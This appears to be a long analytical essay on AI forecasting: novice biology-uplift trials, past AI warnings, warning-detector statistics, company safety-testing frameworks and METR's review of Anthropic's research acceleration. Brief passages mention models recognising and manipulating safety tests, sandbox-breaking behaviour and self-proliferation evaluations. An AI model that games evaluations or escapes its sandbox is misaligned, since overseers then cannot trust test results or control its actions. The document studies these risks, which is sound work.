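The best evidence on that question comes from a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Nobody received instructions for the five tasks, three of which together represented the core of the work needed to produce a virus.

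Of the 77 people with AI models, four completed all three core tasks (5.2%). Of the 76 without them, five did (6.6%).

Too few people succeeded for the trial to measure the models' effect precisely. The 95% interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut a beginner's chances by about three-quarters or more than doubled them. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting about 19% to succeed without AI and 40% with it. Because so few did, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

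The models look better when smaller steps are scored, as they do in arithmetic and hacking tests. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. On one core task, growing human cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Combining all the tasks in one statistical model, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but a modest benefit still seems more likely than none.

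Parry and colleagues had asked their 77 respondents to predict the result before it was public:

| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Forecasters who had underestimated AI's test scores now overestimated how useful it would be. The superforecasters came closest to the actual percentages, and Parry and colleagues suggest that forecasting skill may have mattered more than knowledge of the subject. But the virologists' ratio of 1.3 was the closest to both the actual ratio and the later estimate of 1.4. They erred mainly by expecting far too much of beginners, with or without AI. Only 17 virologists took part, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that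 subject experts may be worth consulting about the effect of AI even when their estimates of the absolute percentages are inaccurate.

### Why high scores and a null trial can both be right

A written test measures whether a model can answer questions for which an expert has already chosen the relevant facts and the right technical terms. A beginner with a failed experiment has to notice what matters, ask about it, recognise a wrong answer and then carry out the advice by hand. A model can therefore do very well on the test and still be of little help to a beginner who gets stuck on one of these steps.

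Much of the models' ability seems to be lost when beginners use them, even before any lab work begins. Hindustan Times reports that beginners who took the Virology Capabilities Test with help from AI scored 28%, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own. The beginners may have used weaker models, which would explain some of the gap. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

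Requiring success on all three core tasks also hides partial help. The models were useful for growing cells but often gave wrong answers on another core task, and anyone who fails that task fails the whole sequence.

The result of a new trial would depend on why the beginners failed. A better model would not help them much if they mostly lacked *tacit knowledge*, the hands-on skill that people gain from practice, but it could change the result quickly if they failed because the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study for SecureBio and RAND, examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was frequently wrong and that models from 2026 were more accurate. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, had already told Hindustan Times that the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but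 were wrong". A lack of tacit knowledge probably mattered too, but it was not the only obstacle.

The models in the trial were out of date by the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026. Participants had mainly used models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, with GPT-5 available only for the last two weeks, and Anthropic had since released Claude Opus 4.6. The trial also ended only four weeks into Amodei's two-to-three-year window. *AI and Biological Risk*, a 2025 forecast, gave late 2025 as its median date for AI that could help novices acquire and use biological weapons, and the trial had finished before then. The null result is evidence against the view that mid-2025 models had already made beginners competent, but it can't settle either forecast.

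Respondents to Parry and colleagues' survey may have given the trial's result too much weight. After seeing it, they lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also predicted that only 7% of beginners with AI would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts imply very slow progress, and they came before Rodriguez and colleagues published evidence that newer models give better advice. In the same survey, respondents said they would put the outbreak risk at 0.7% if a trial showed that AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%. Repeating the trial with current models would be one of the more useful experiments to run.

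Better tests may help in the meantime because they are much quicker than an eight-week trial. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks that require a model to interpret raw results from routine experiments. OpenAI designed them to include the failed experiments and conflicting observations that tests based on published figures may leave out. The tasks test only the model, so they don't measure what a beginner could do with it.

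### The judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic already treats its leading models as past the threshold for known weapons, so it now tests mainly for a higher one. A model would reach it if it could replace, or greatly speed up, the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a *new* chemical or biological weapon. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached this threshold.

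It based the judgement partly on an exercise in which teams of experts used the model to work on demanding research problems for up to 16 hours. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished in time without it. But no team's plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often misjudged how new an idea was and which technical details mattered.

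The amount of expert work the model could save had nearly doubled, but the plans remained poor. The increase is worrying if the threshold is about speeding up experts, while the poor plans are reassuring if it is about replacing their judgement. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but complains that nobody outside the company knows what result would have changed it. OpenAI had the same problem with its tripwire in 2024.

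For now, Anthropic relies on controlling access. The widely available version of the model, Claude Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks, and organisations must apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Early figures showed about 40% fewer biology blocks than with the previous version. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust, which would mean most of the removed blocks had affected harmless requests.

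Mowshowitz expects these models to become suddenly more capable at some point, when someone finds a way round the weaknesses that still hold them back. He doubts that Anthropic's method would catch this in advance. His concern is plausible because the reassuring part of the evidence is the model's poor judgement, which better elicitation might correct. The exercise measured what particular experts did with Mythos 5.2 in 16 hours, and a team with more time might find the missing technique after Anthropic has released the model.

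## Which warnings proved false or too early?

Nobody has yet settled whether AI can guide a beginner to a biological weapon, but enough time has passed to judge several older warnings. The clearest false alarms concerned what people would do with AI. OpenAI feared in 2019 that people would misuse a language model to produce convincing fake news, and many people expected AI to mislead voters on a large scale in 2024. Forecasts of what the models would be able to do more often came true later than predicted. In one widely reported forecast, journalists made the opposite mistake, writing that progress had stalled just before it sped up.

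### OpenAI's GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually convincing text for its time, but withheld the largest version because it feared misuse. Some researchers considered this a wise precaution and others a publicity stunt, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. OpenAI released the model in stages, starting with a version that had 124 million parameters and ending with the full 1.5 billion in November.

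The last announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, reports a Cornell University survey in which people gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10. The next largest model scored 6.72 and the one below it 6.07, so the last increase in size added little credibility. Terrorism researchers showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. But after nine months, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although it acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

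OpenAI was right about the ability, but its warning about the harm was wrong, or at least far too early. Its caution can't explain why the harm didn't appear, because others soon had the same technology. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, several outside researchers replicated GPT-2 in whole or in part during 2019. From November of that year, anyone could download the full model. Far more powerful models became available later, and the predicted flood of effective propaganda still didn't appear.

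Releasing GPT-2 in stages had little downside, though, and OpenAI had never said that misuse was certain. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release was not very useful because others could easily copy the work, but that it might set a helpful precedent.

### AI and the 2024 elections

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world, and said that AI was amplifying it. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case of AI use that Wired magazine had collected from that year's elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. One candidate who had lost his voice, for example, openly used a cloned one to talk to voters.

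For each of the other 39, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that hiring a video editor or voice actor to make something similar without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. The best-known American case was a recorded phone call in which a copy of President Biden's voice told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. A human impersonator could have recorded it. The News Literacy Project separately counted seven times as many fakes made without AI as with it.

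The collection contains only cases that somebody noticed, so a fake that fooled everyone would be missing. The cost estimates are for single fakes, while AI can produce thousands of different ones. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that distribution is the bottleneck, since more fakes would only compete for the attention of the same partisans. They had predicted before the elections that AI would not cause a disaster of this kind. That prediction gave them a stake in the result, but it was also one of the few correct forecasts on the subject.

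*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a different explanation. Influencers and political consultants mostly made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote their own side, because deception could bring legal trouble and damage their reputations. If that is the main reason for the quiet year, deceptive use could increase once campaigns worry less about being caught.

People who warned in 2024 that AI would fill political advertising were about two years early. Campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 US midterm elections, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Nieman Lab's November 2026 article *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads*. Some advertisers only used AI in place of stock footage, but others made deepfakes, including an invented monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. Fortune reported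 that more than 70% of the 220 AI-made videos the Wesleyan Media Project had found by mid-October did not disclose the use of AI. The spending doesn't show whether the advertisements changed any votes, which is what people had feared most.

### Ninety percent of the code

On 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in 12 months. He was answering a question about jobs (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025), and he added that programmers would still have to decide what an application should do and whether its design was secure. He didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it.

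The forecast's six months ended in September 2025. In October, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that the forecast had probably not come true, even when read charitably as being about Anthropic alone. The same month, Amodei said the 90% figure was "absolutely true now" at Anthropic and some companies it worked with, according to Mint's *90% of code at Anthropic now written by AI*. In January 2026, the head of Anthropic's programming product said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026).

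In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026. But Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line or a whole set of changes. Google's share was lower, at 50% in late 2025 and 75% in 2026, according to Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written*. Amodei's forecast was clearly wrong as a prediction about the whole industry.

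AI's share of the code can also pass 90% without AI replacing any code that people would have written. According to the filing, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Suppose that people wrote all the code in 2024 and that each engineer still writes as much by hand. Handwritten code would then make up about 2% of the total (one part in 45), and AI's share would be about 98%.

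At Anthropic, then, the forecast took at most 18 months to come true, instead of six. It was wrong about the date but useful to anyone who took it as a reason to prepare. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, also attributes its misses more to timing than to direction. Of 69 predictions, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. In 2023, for instance, it predicted that somebody would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year, which happened later. It rightly counts such cases as misses, because otherwise a forecaster could claim success whenever an event eventually happened.

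Short deadlines can also be unfair to forecasters. The commentator Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. None did, so his Brier score is 0.36. About eight months after his deadline, OpenAI announced a solution from a later model. A researcher who expected the first such solution in 2054, and gave it no chance in 2025, would have a perfect score of 0 on the same question. To tell the two forecasters apart, one has to ask both for probabilities at several dates.

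### How optimistic are company leaders?

Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever AI company leaders expect in six months takes six to 18 months, which would make them only slightly too optimistic. Amodei's forecast about code fits that rule if read as a forecast about Anthropic. His remark in the same March 2025 conversation that Anthropic's models might require its next level of safeguards that year also fits. Anthropic adopted those safeguards two months later, although this forecast was easier to get right because the company makes that decision itself.

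Some other forecasts fit less well. The blogger jessicata, in *2025 in AI predictions*, collected many of them:

| Forecast | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk: AI will probably be smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Did not happen on time |
| Musk: superintelligence, "smarter than any human at anything" | End of 2026, "for sure" | Has not happened |
| Mustafa Suleyman: AI can act over "infinitely long time horizons" | End of 2026 | No existing test could confirm it |

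Eight of 11 forecasts about 2025 expected too much of AI, according to jessicata. One social media user, for example, predicted a score of 75% on a very hard general-knowledge exam, but the best model scored 37.2%. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts only one hit among five settled forecasts. The misses include predictions by Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The site is small, uses AI models to check its verdicts, and deliberately picks the loudest predictions.

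That choice explains much of the conflict with Todd, who found that almost everyone had expected too little. Expert panels ask every member the same questions, including those who expect nothing remarkable. A list of public predictions leaves those people out, because someone who expects an ordinary year seldom announces it. As jessicata acknowledges, people who make striking short-term predictions are more likely to believe that AI will soon be impressive.

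Todd's rule is also very lenient. It allows an event to take up to three times as long as the leader said, so Musk's first forecast, made about a year ahead, would have until late 2027 to come true. The rule corrects the date but not the stated confidence. Someone who says "for sure" has given a probability of about 100%, and will get a Brier score of about 1 if the event doesn't happen by the predicted date, even if it happens soon after.

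The leaders did worse when they forecast how AI would affect society. Altman had warned that whole categories of jobs could vanish, but in May 2026 he said OpenAI had been roughly right about technology and "pretty wrong on the social and economic implications" (Thubron, *Sam Altman is "delighted" his AI jobs apocalypse prediction was wrong*). Amodei had said in 2025 that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. That forecast runs until 2030, but he too had begun to emphasise productivity rather than job losses. The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* notes that both men changed their tone as their companies prepared to sell shares to the public, so the change may not reflect evidence alone.

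In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss because the number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That growth is good evidence against his advice, but it doesn't show whether software had become better than radiologists at reading scans, which is what he had predicted.

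Todd's adjustment therefore seems most useful for claims about a specific technical ability that a leader's own staff are already developing. It helps little with claims about superintelligence or jobs.

### The wall that wasn't there

In November 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever suggested that simply making models bigger no longer brought proportional gains. The Information and Bloomberg had just reported similar slowdowns at Google and Anthropic, and many articles then declared that AI progress had hit a wall. On 20 December, OpenAI announced o3. According to an essay in Time, o3 set records on several of the hardest benchmarks, including about 72% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems on which the best score a year earlier had been 4.4%.

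Sutskever's narrower point was reasonable, since the prediction error of OpenAI's released models changed little for almost three years after GPT-4. The mistake was to treat one way of improving models as the only one. The gains in o3 came largely from reinforcement learning, and OpenAI had published results from its first reasoning model in September, two months before the reports.

A false report of a slowdown is at least as harmful as a false alarm, but people are less likely to notice it because it leads them to do nothing. According to Time, many mainstream news sites didn't mention o3 for weeks after its announcement, and some still ran headlines about a slowdown. Their readers began 2025 with the wrong idea of where AI was heading.

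### Why a good detector raises false alarms

Even an excellent warning system will usually be wrong when it raises an alarm, if the events it looks for are rare. Suppose that companies release 100 models and that five of them are real capability jumps. A detector catches 90% of the jumps and wrongly flags 10% of the other releases. On average it raises 4.5 correct alarms and 9.5 false ones, 14 in all, so only about a third are right. In general, if a share $b$ of releases are jumps, and the detector catches a share $d$ of them and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, the chance that an alarm is correct is

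$$\frac{bd}{bd+(1-b)f}$$

With these numbers, the chance of a jump after an alarm is 0.045/(0.045 + 0.095), or 32%, which is still higher than the 5% chance without that information. If there is no alarm, the chance falls to about 0.6%.

Whether this is good enough depends on how harmful the mistakes are. Suppose that preparing for a jump means a loss of one unit each time, that a jump without preparation means a loss of ten, and that preparation always works.

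| Policy | Alarms | Share correct | Jumps missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore all warnings | 0 | – | 5 | 50 |
| Detector that catches 90% and wrongly flags 10% | 14 | 32% | 0.5 | 19 |
| Stricter detector that catches 50% and wrongly flags 1% | 3.5 | 72% | 2.5 | 28 |
| Prepare for every release | 100 | 5% | 0 | 100 |

The stricter detector would have a much better reputation, because nearly three-quarters of its alarms are correct, but its total loss is about 50% higher than that of the detector whose alarms are usually false. If each jump that caught people unprepared caused a loss of only two units, the stricter detector would have the lowest total, at about 8.5 units, compared with 10 for ignoring all warnings and 15 for the other detector. A list of false alarms is therefore not enough to show that a warning system is bad without also knowing how many jumps it caught,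 how many it missed and how much loss each kind of error caused.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A useful warning can also look like a false alarm in the record because people acted on it. If security researchers warn that criminals will soon use AI to attack hospitals, and the hospitals replace their vulnerable software in time, the attacks may never happen.

Warnings that prompt people to act are hard to score because only one version of events takes place. A forecaster might give a 40% chance of a major attack if nobody prepares and a 5% chance if hospitals do. If the hospitals then prepare and no attack happens, the 5% forecast gets an excellent Brier score of 0.0025, but the 40% forecast, which persuaded the hospitals to act, remains untested.

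Anyone whose prediction fails can claim afterwards that the warning prevented the harm, so the claim needs evidence. Someone must have taken a precaution early enough and large enough to matter. The danger should also appear where the precaution was missing, such as in hospitals that did nothing or in tests of a model without safeguards. Forecasters can help by naming in advance the precautions that would change their minds.

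The GPT-2 warning can't be credited with preventing the harm it predicted, because that harm didn't follow even after OpenAI released the full model. The election warnings may deserve a little credit. Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering election questions late in the US campaign, and US regulators fined the man behind the fake Biden call $6 million. But these steps didn't stop people from making simple fakes without AI, so they can't be the main reason AI mattered less than expected. Public alarm may have done more good than either step if it made consultants more afraid of being caught, but nobody has measured that effect.

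A warning about an ability is easier to check than one about harm, because a hospital's new software can prevent harm without changing what a model can do in a test. Companies can still distort the record by delaying a model or keeping it secret.

### Signals, noise and lost trust

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter studied why the United States failed to heed warnings of the Japanese attack. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages in 1941, and on 27 November Washington sent its Pacific commanders an explicit war warning. Wohlstetter argued that the United States had enough *signals*, meaning clues to the coming attack, but too much *noise*, meaning information that was irrelevant or pointed elsewhere. Much of the noise suggested an attack in Southeast Asia, and the army in Hawaii prepared mainly for sabotage. The signals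 became obvious only after the attack, when people knew which ones to look for.

Hindsight also affects the record of AI forecasts. jessicata's collection for 2025 includes Eric Schmidt's prediction of world-class AI mathematicians, which is easy to pick out as a signal now, and a prediction that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Neither forecaster gave a calculation that readers could have used to decide which to believe. Counting only the warnings that came true would make the jumps of 2026 look far more foreseeable than they were.

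Repeated false alarms make the problem worse. Before the air attack on Pearl Harbor, the crew of an American destroyer reported firing on a submarine near the harbour entrance. Officers waited for confirmation because many submarine reports in the preceding months had been mistaken. With the detector that is right a third of the time, the chance that the first three alarms will all be false is nearly one in three, and many people will have stopped listening by the fourth.

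Something similar may have happened with Claude Mythos Preview. When Anthropic withheld the model in April 2026, The Decoder's coverage and Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?* both opened with GPT-2. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Marcus wrote that he felt "we were played". He had specific objections, including that Anthropic had run one test with a browser protection switched off, so his doubts did not come only from past alarms. But a reader replied that calling a model too dangerous to release seemed to be a common trick for getting headlines.

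When OpenAI issued its warning in 2019, it could only describe what people might do with convincing text. Anthropic based its warning on thousands of suspected software flaws and a set of working attacks, and the affected companies could check them.

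## Do company safety tests warn before a threshold is crossed?

Anthropic had evidence for its warning about Claude Mythos Preview because it had tested the model before release. Such tests can show that a model is already dangerous. AI companies also want to use them to predict when the next model will be dangerous, so that safeguards are ready in time, but this has proved much harder. The companies have dropped most of their fixed rules for how often to test and how large a safety buffer to leave. In 2026, Anthropic's most concrete tests of its models' ability to speed up AI research became too easy just as that ability was growing quickly.

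### How a warning test is supposed to work

A company first chooses a capability threshold, such as the ability to help a beginner make a known biological weapon. Safeguards may take months to build, so the company needs warning before a model reaches the threshold. It therefore writes an easier test that models should pass some time earlier, which leaves a safety buffer below the threshold. The company has to test often enough that no model can cross the whole buffer between tests.

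Under its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic would test its models after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. It would design the tests to give a warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the threshold. A model that just missed the warning level could therefore increase fourfold in effective compute before the next test and still need another 1.5-fold increase to reach the threshold.

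The current policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), uses ninefold growth in effective compute a year as an example of normal progress. At that rate, the time needed to grow by a factor of $k$ is

$$12 \times \frac{\ln k}{\ln 9} \text{ months}$$

The sixfold buffer would last about ten months, and the fourfold gap between tests would last about seven and a half, leaving a little over two months to spare. If progress were twice as fast, all three periods would halve.

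Anthropic abandoned the sixfold buffer in October 2024, explaining that the science of testing was not mature enough to determine precisely how large a buffer should be. It replaced the number with informal estimates of how further development would affect a model's results. It also stopped choosing its tests in advance. Instead, its staff had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, using whatever tests seemed most accurate at the time. This made the policy more flexible, but no particular result would automatically trigger a warning.

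OpenAI and Google DeepMind use similar systems. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework relies on quick automated tests, with results that indicate a model may have reached a threshold, followed by slower studies with experts. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has an *alert threshold*, meant to identify a model that might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. DeepMind may change the alert threshold or test more often if progress becomes too fast for its buffer. Both companies, like Anthropic, began with more definite rules about when to test:

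| Company | Testing rule in its first version | Testing rule in a later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, or three months of later improvements | A risk report every three to six months (July 2026) |
| OpenAI | Every twofold increase in effective compute | Before major releases, with no fixed multiple (April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Every sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of later improvements | Regularly, with no fixed multiple (September 2025) |

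Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. An earlier version of the policy allowed it to release a model only if the model was far enough from the thresholds or had the required safeguards. Anthropic now separates what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow the recommendations if its competitors don't. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI policy research centre, judges that it is better to be honest about such limits than to keep commitments the company would not follow in practice. GovAI counts 11 other companies with similar frameworks.

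DeepMind's system gave an early warning in 2025, as intended. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold on hacking tests, and DeepMind concluded that a revised model might reach the dangerous level within months. DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, as still below that level. OpenAI had much less notice with Astra, because the warning came from tests on Astra itself.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers forecasts as well as tests. A company that signs the safety chapter must give its best estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its existing models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions. It must also set a safety margin that accounts for how accurate similar assessments have been in the past.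 These forecasts would be worth scoring, but the public may never see the dates, because a company sends its full framework to the EU's AI Office and may publish only a summary.

### When a jump is larger than the buffer

Suppose that a company sets its warning test six months of normal progress below a threshold, and that its current model just misses the warning level. Two months later, it trains another model. If progress has been normal, the new model triggers the warning while still four months below the threshold. But if the new model is seven months ahead of the trend, as Epoch AI estimated for Mythos Preview's hacking ability, it is nine months of normal progress beyond the current model and three months past the threshold. The first model to trigger the warning is then already dangerous, even though the company ran every test and read the results correctly.

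If the buffer covers $b$ months of normal progress, the last test was $t$ months ago, and the new model is $j$ months ahead of the trend, the remaining margin is $b - t - j$ months.

| Safety buffer | New model on trend | New model seven months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 months below the threshold | 3 months above it |
| 9 months | 7 months below | At the threshold |
| 12 months | 10 months below | 3 months below |

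A wider buffer gives more protection, but the company has to pay for safeguards earlier and restrict more models that turn out to be harmless. Better prompts and tools can also use up part of the buffer after the test, even without a new model. Testing more often reduces $t$ but not $j$, so with a six-month buffer, even a company that tested every day would have been one month too late.

A late warning is still useful if the danger comes from customers, because the company can withhold the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but it is less useful if the danger comes from the company's own use. All these tests may give the wrong result if a model recognises them and behaves differently, and Anthropic expects models to get better at detecting and manipulating tests.

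### Forecasting the test results

A company can try to get more warning by forecasting when models will score highly on its tests. Mary Phuong, Matthew Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They tested Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion, hacking, reasoning about themselves and *self-proliferation*, which includes obtaining money and computers and setting up copies of a model. They found no strong dangerous abilities. Professional forecasters then estimated that models would first score highly between about 2025 and 2029, depending on the ability.

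Results on similar tests suggest that the early part of that range was reasonable for at least two of the abilities. In tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself, AISI saw success rates rise from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was scoring close to the maximum on widely used hacking tests. However, these were not the tests the forecasters had been asked about, so the results can't settle whether the forecasts were right. DeepMind moved to harder hacking tests in 2025, which was sensible for safety but made the old forecasts harder to score.

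### A threshold for AI research

The best-documented threshold of 2026 is for AI that speeds up AI research. It affects all the other thresholds, because faster research would use up every safety buffer sooner. Anthropic added such a threshold in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, and changed the definition again in April and July 2026.

Under the July definition, Anthropic's models cross the threshold if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI causes a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. The second condition requires that Anthropic see or expect progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect and twice the fastest rate it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. Automation must also plausibly be a substantial cause, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster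 progress.

Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year instead of ninefold. This requires much more than doubling each researcher's output.

Under the July revision, Anthropic also would not count the threshold as crossed if AI only kept progress going at its old rate when it would otherwise have slowed, even if research was then twice as fast as it would be without AI. The company wants to detect the start of a process in which AI improves AI faster and faster, and acknowledges that this has been difficult to define.

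The definition leaves little time for a warning. Anthropic can measure a growth rate only after it has built several models, and by then the faster growth is already under way. It could act earlier on an *expected* doubling, but that requires a forecast. Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are easier to measure or come earlier, with lighter safeguards, but the July policy doesn't include any for AI research.

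### From "very low" to "not yet by a factor of 2"

In its first risk report, in February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR reviewed that part of the report in May and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the argument.

Many of METR's objections concerned a survey of Anthropic staff who used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More importantly, Anthropic had considered whether AI could fully automate research but had overlooked the possibility that it could substantially speed up research before then. By November, that possibility had become the main concern.

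METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field. With only Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic therefore seems to have been right, but some of the best evidence for its conclusion appeared only after people had started using the model. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's report also relied heavily on unpublished evidence, such as the company's own tests of AI research skills.

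In its next risk report, published in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company's most concrete tests had also begun to saturate, as Benzinga (2026) reports. When models saturate a warning test, they have already reached the level it was meant to detect. Anthropic no longer had a rule for what to do next, so its staff had to use their judgement.

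*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the August report with a private version that METR also read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was that progress was just under twice as fast. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

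The public wording was literally correct if the figure was 1.97, but nobody can measure the pace of research accurately enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. A reader would naturally have assumed that Anthropic was some way below its threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold".

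### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published a larger study alongside that review on 5 November. Its staff had worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, hiring and AI use. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free in the analysis. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of what they could do.

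Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions. They would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was the growth in Anthropic's internal index, the AECI, which METR analysed in several ways:

| Basis of the estimate | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
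|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval makes the index look more precise than it is, because it covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models. The result also depends on an assumption about how task difficulty varies, and Brinsa notes that most of the alternatives METR tried fitted the data about equally well.

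According to Bot Mutiny, the figure of 1.4 has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR had other evidence for its estimate of 2, but most of it isn't public.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. By October 2026, METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it was very uncertain. If the pace of progress had doubled, that share would mean AI alone had made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

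AI was mostly helping people instead of working alone. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more. METR judged that AI could not yet make very important contributions to model training entirely by itself, but staff described signs that this might change soon. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. According to Infobae, it was not confident about this because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

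### Twelve times faster, or twice as fast?

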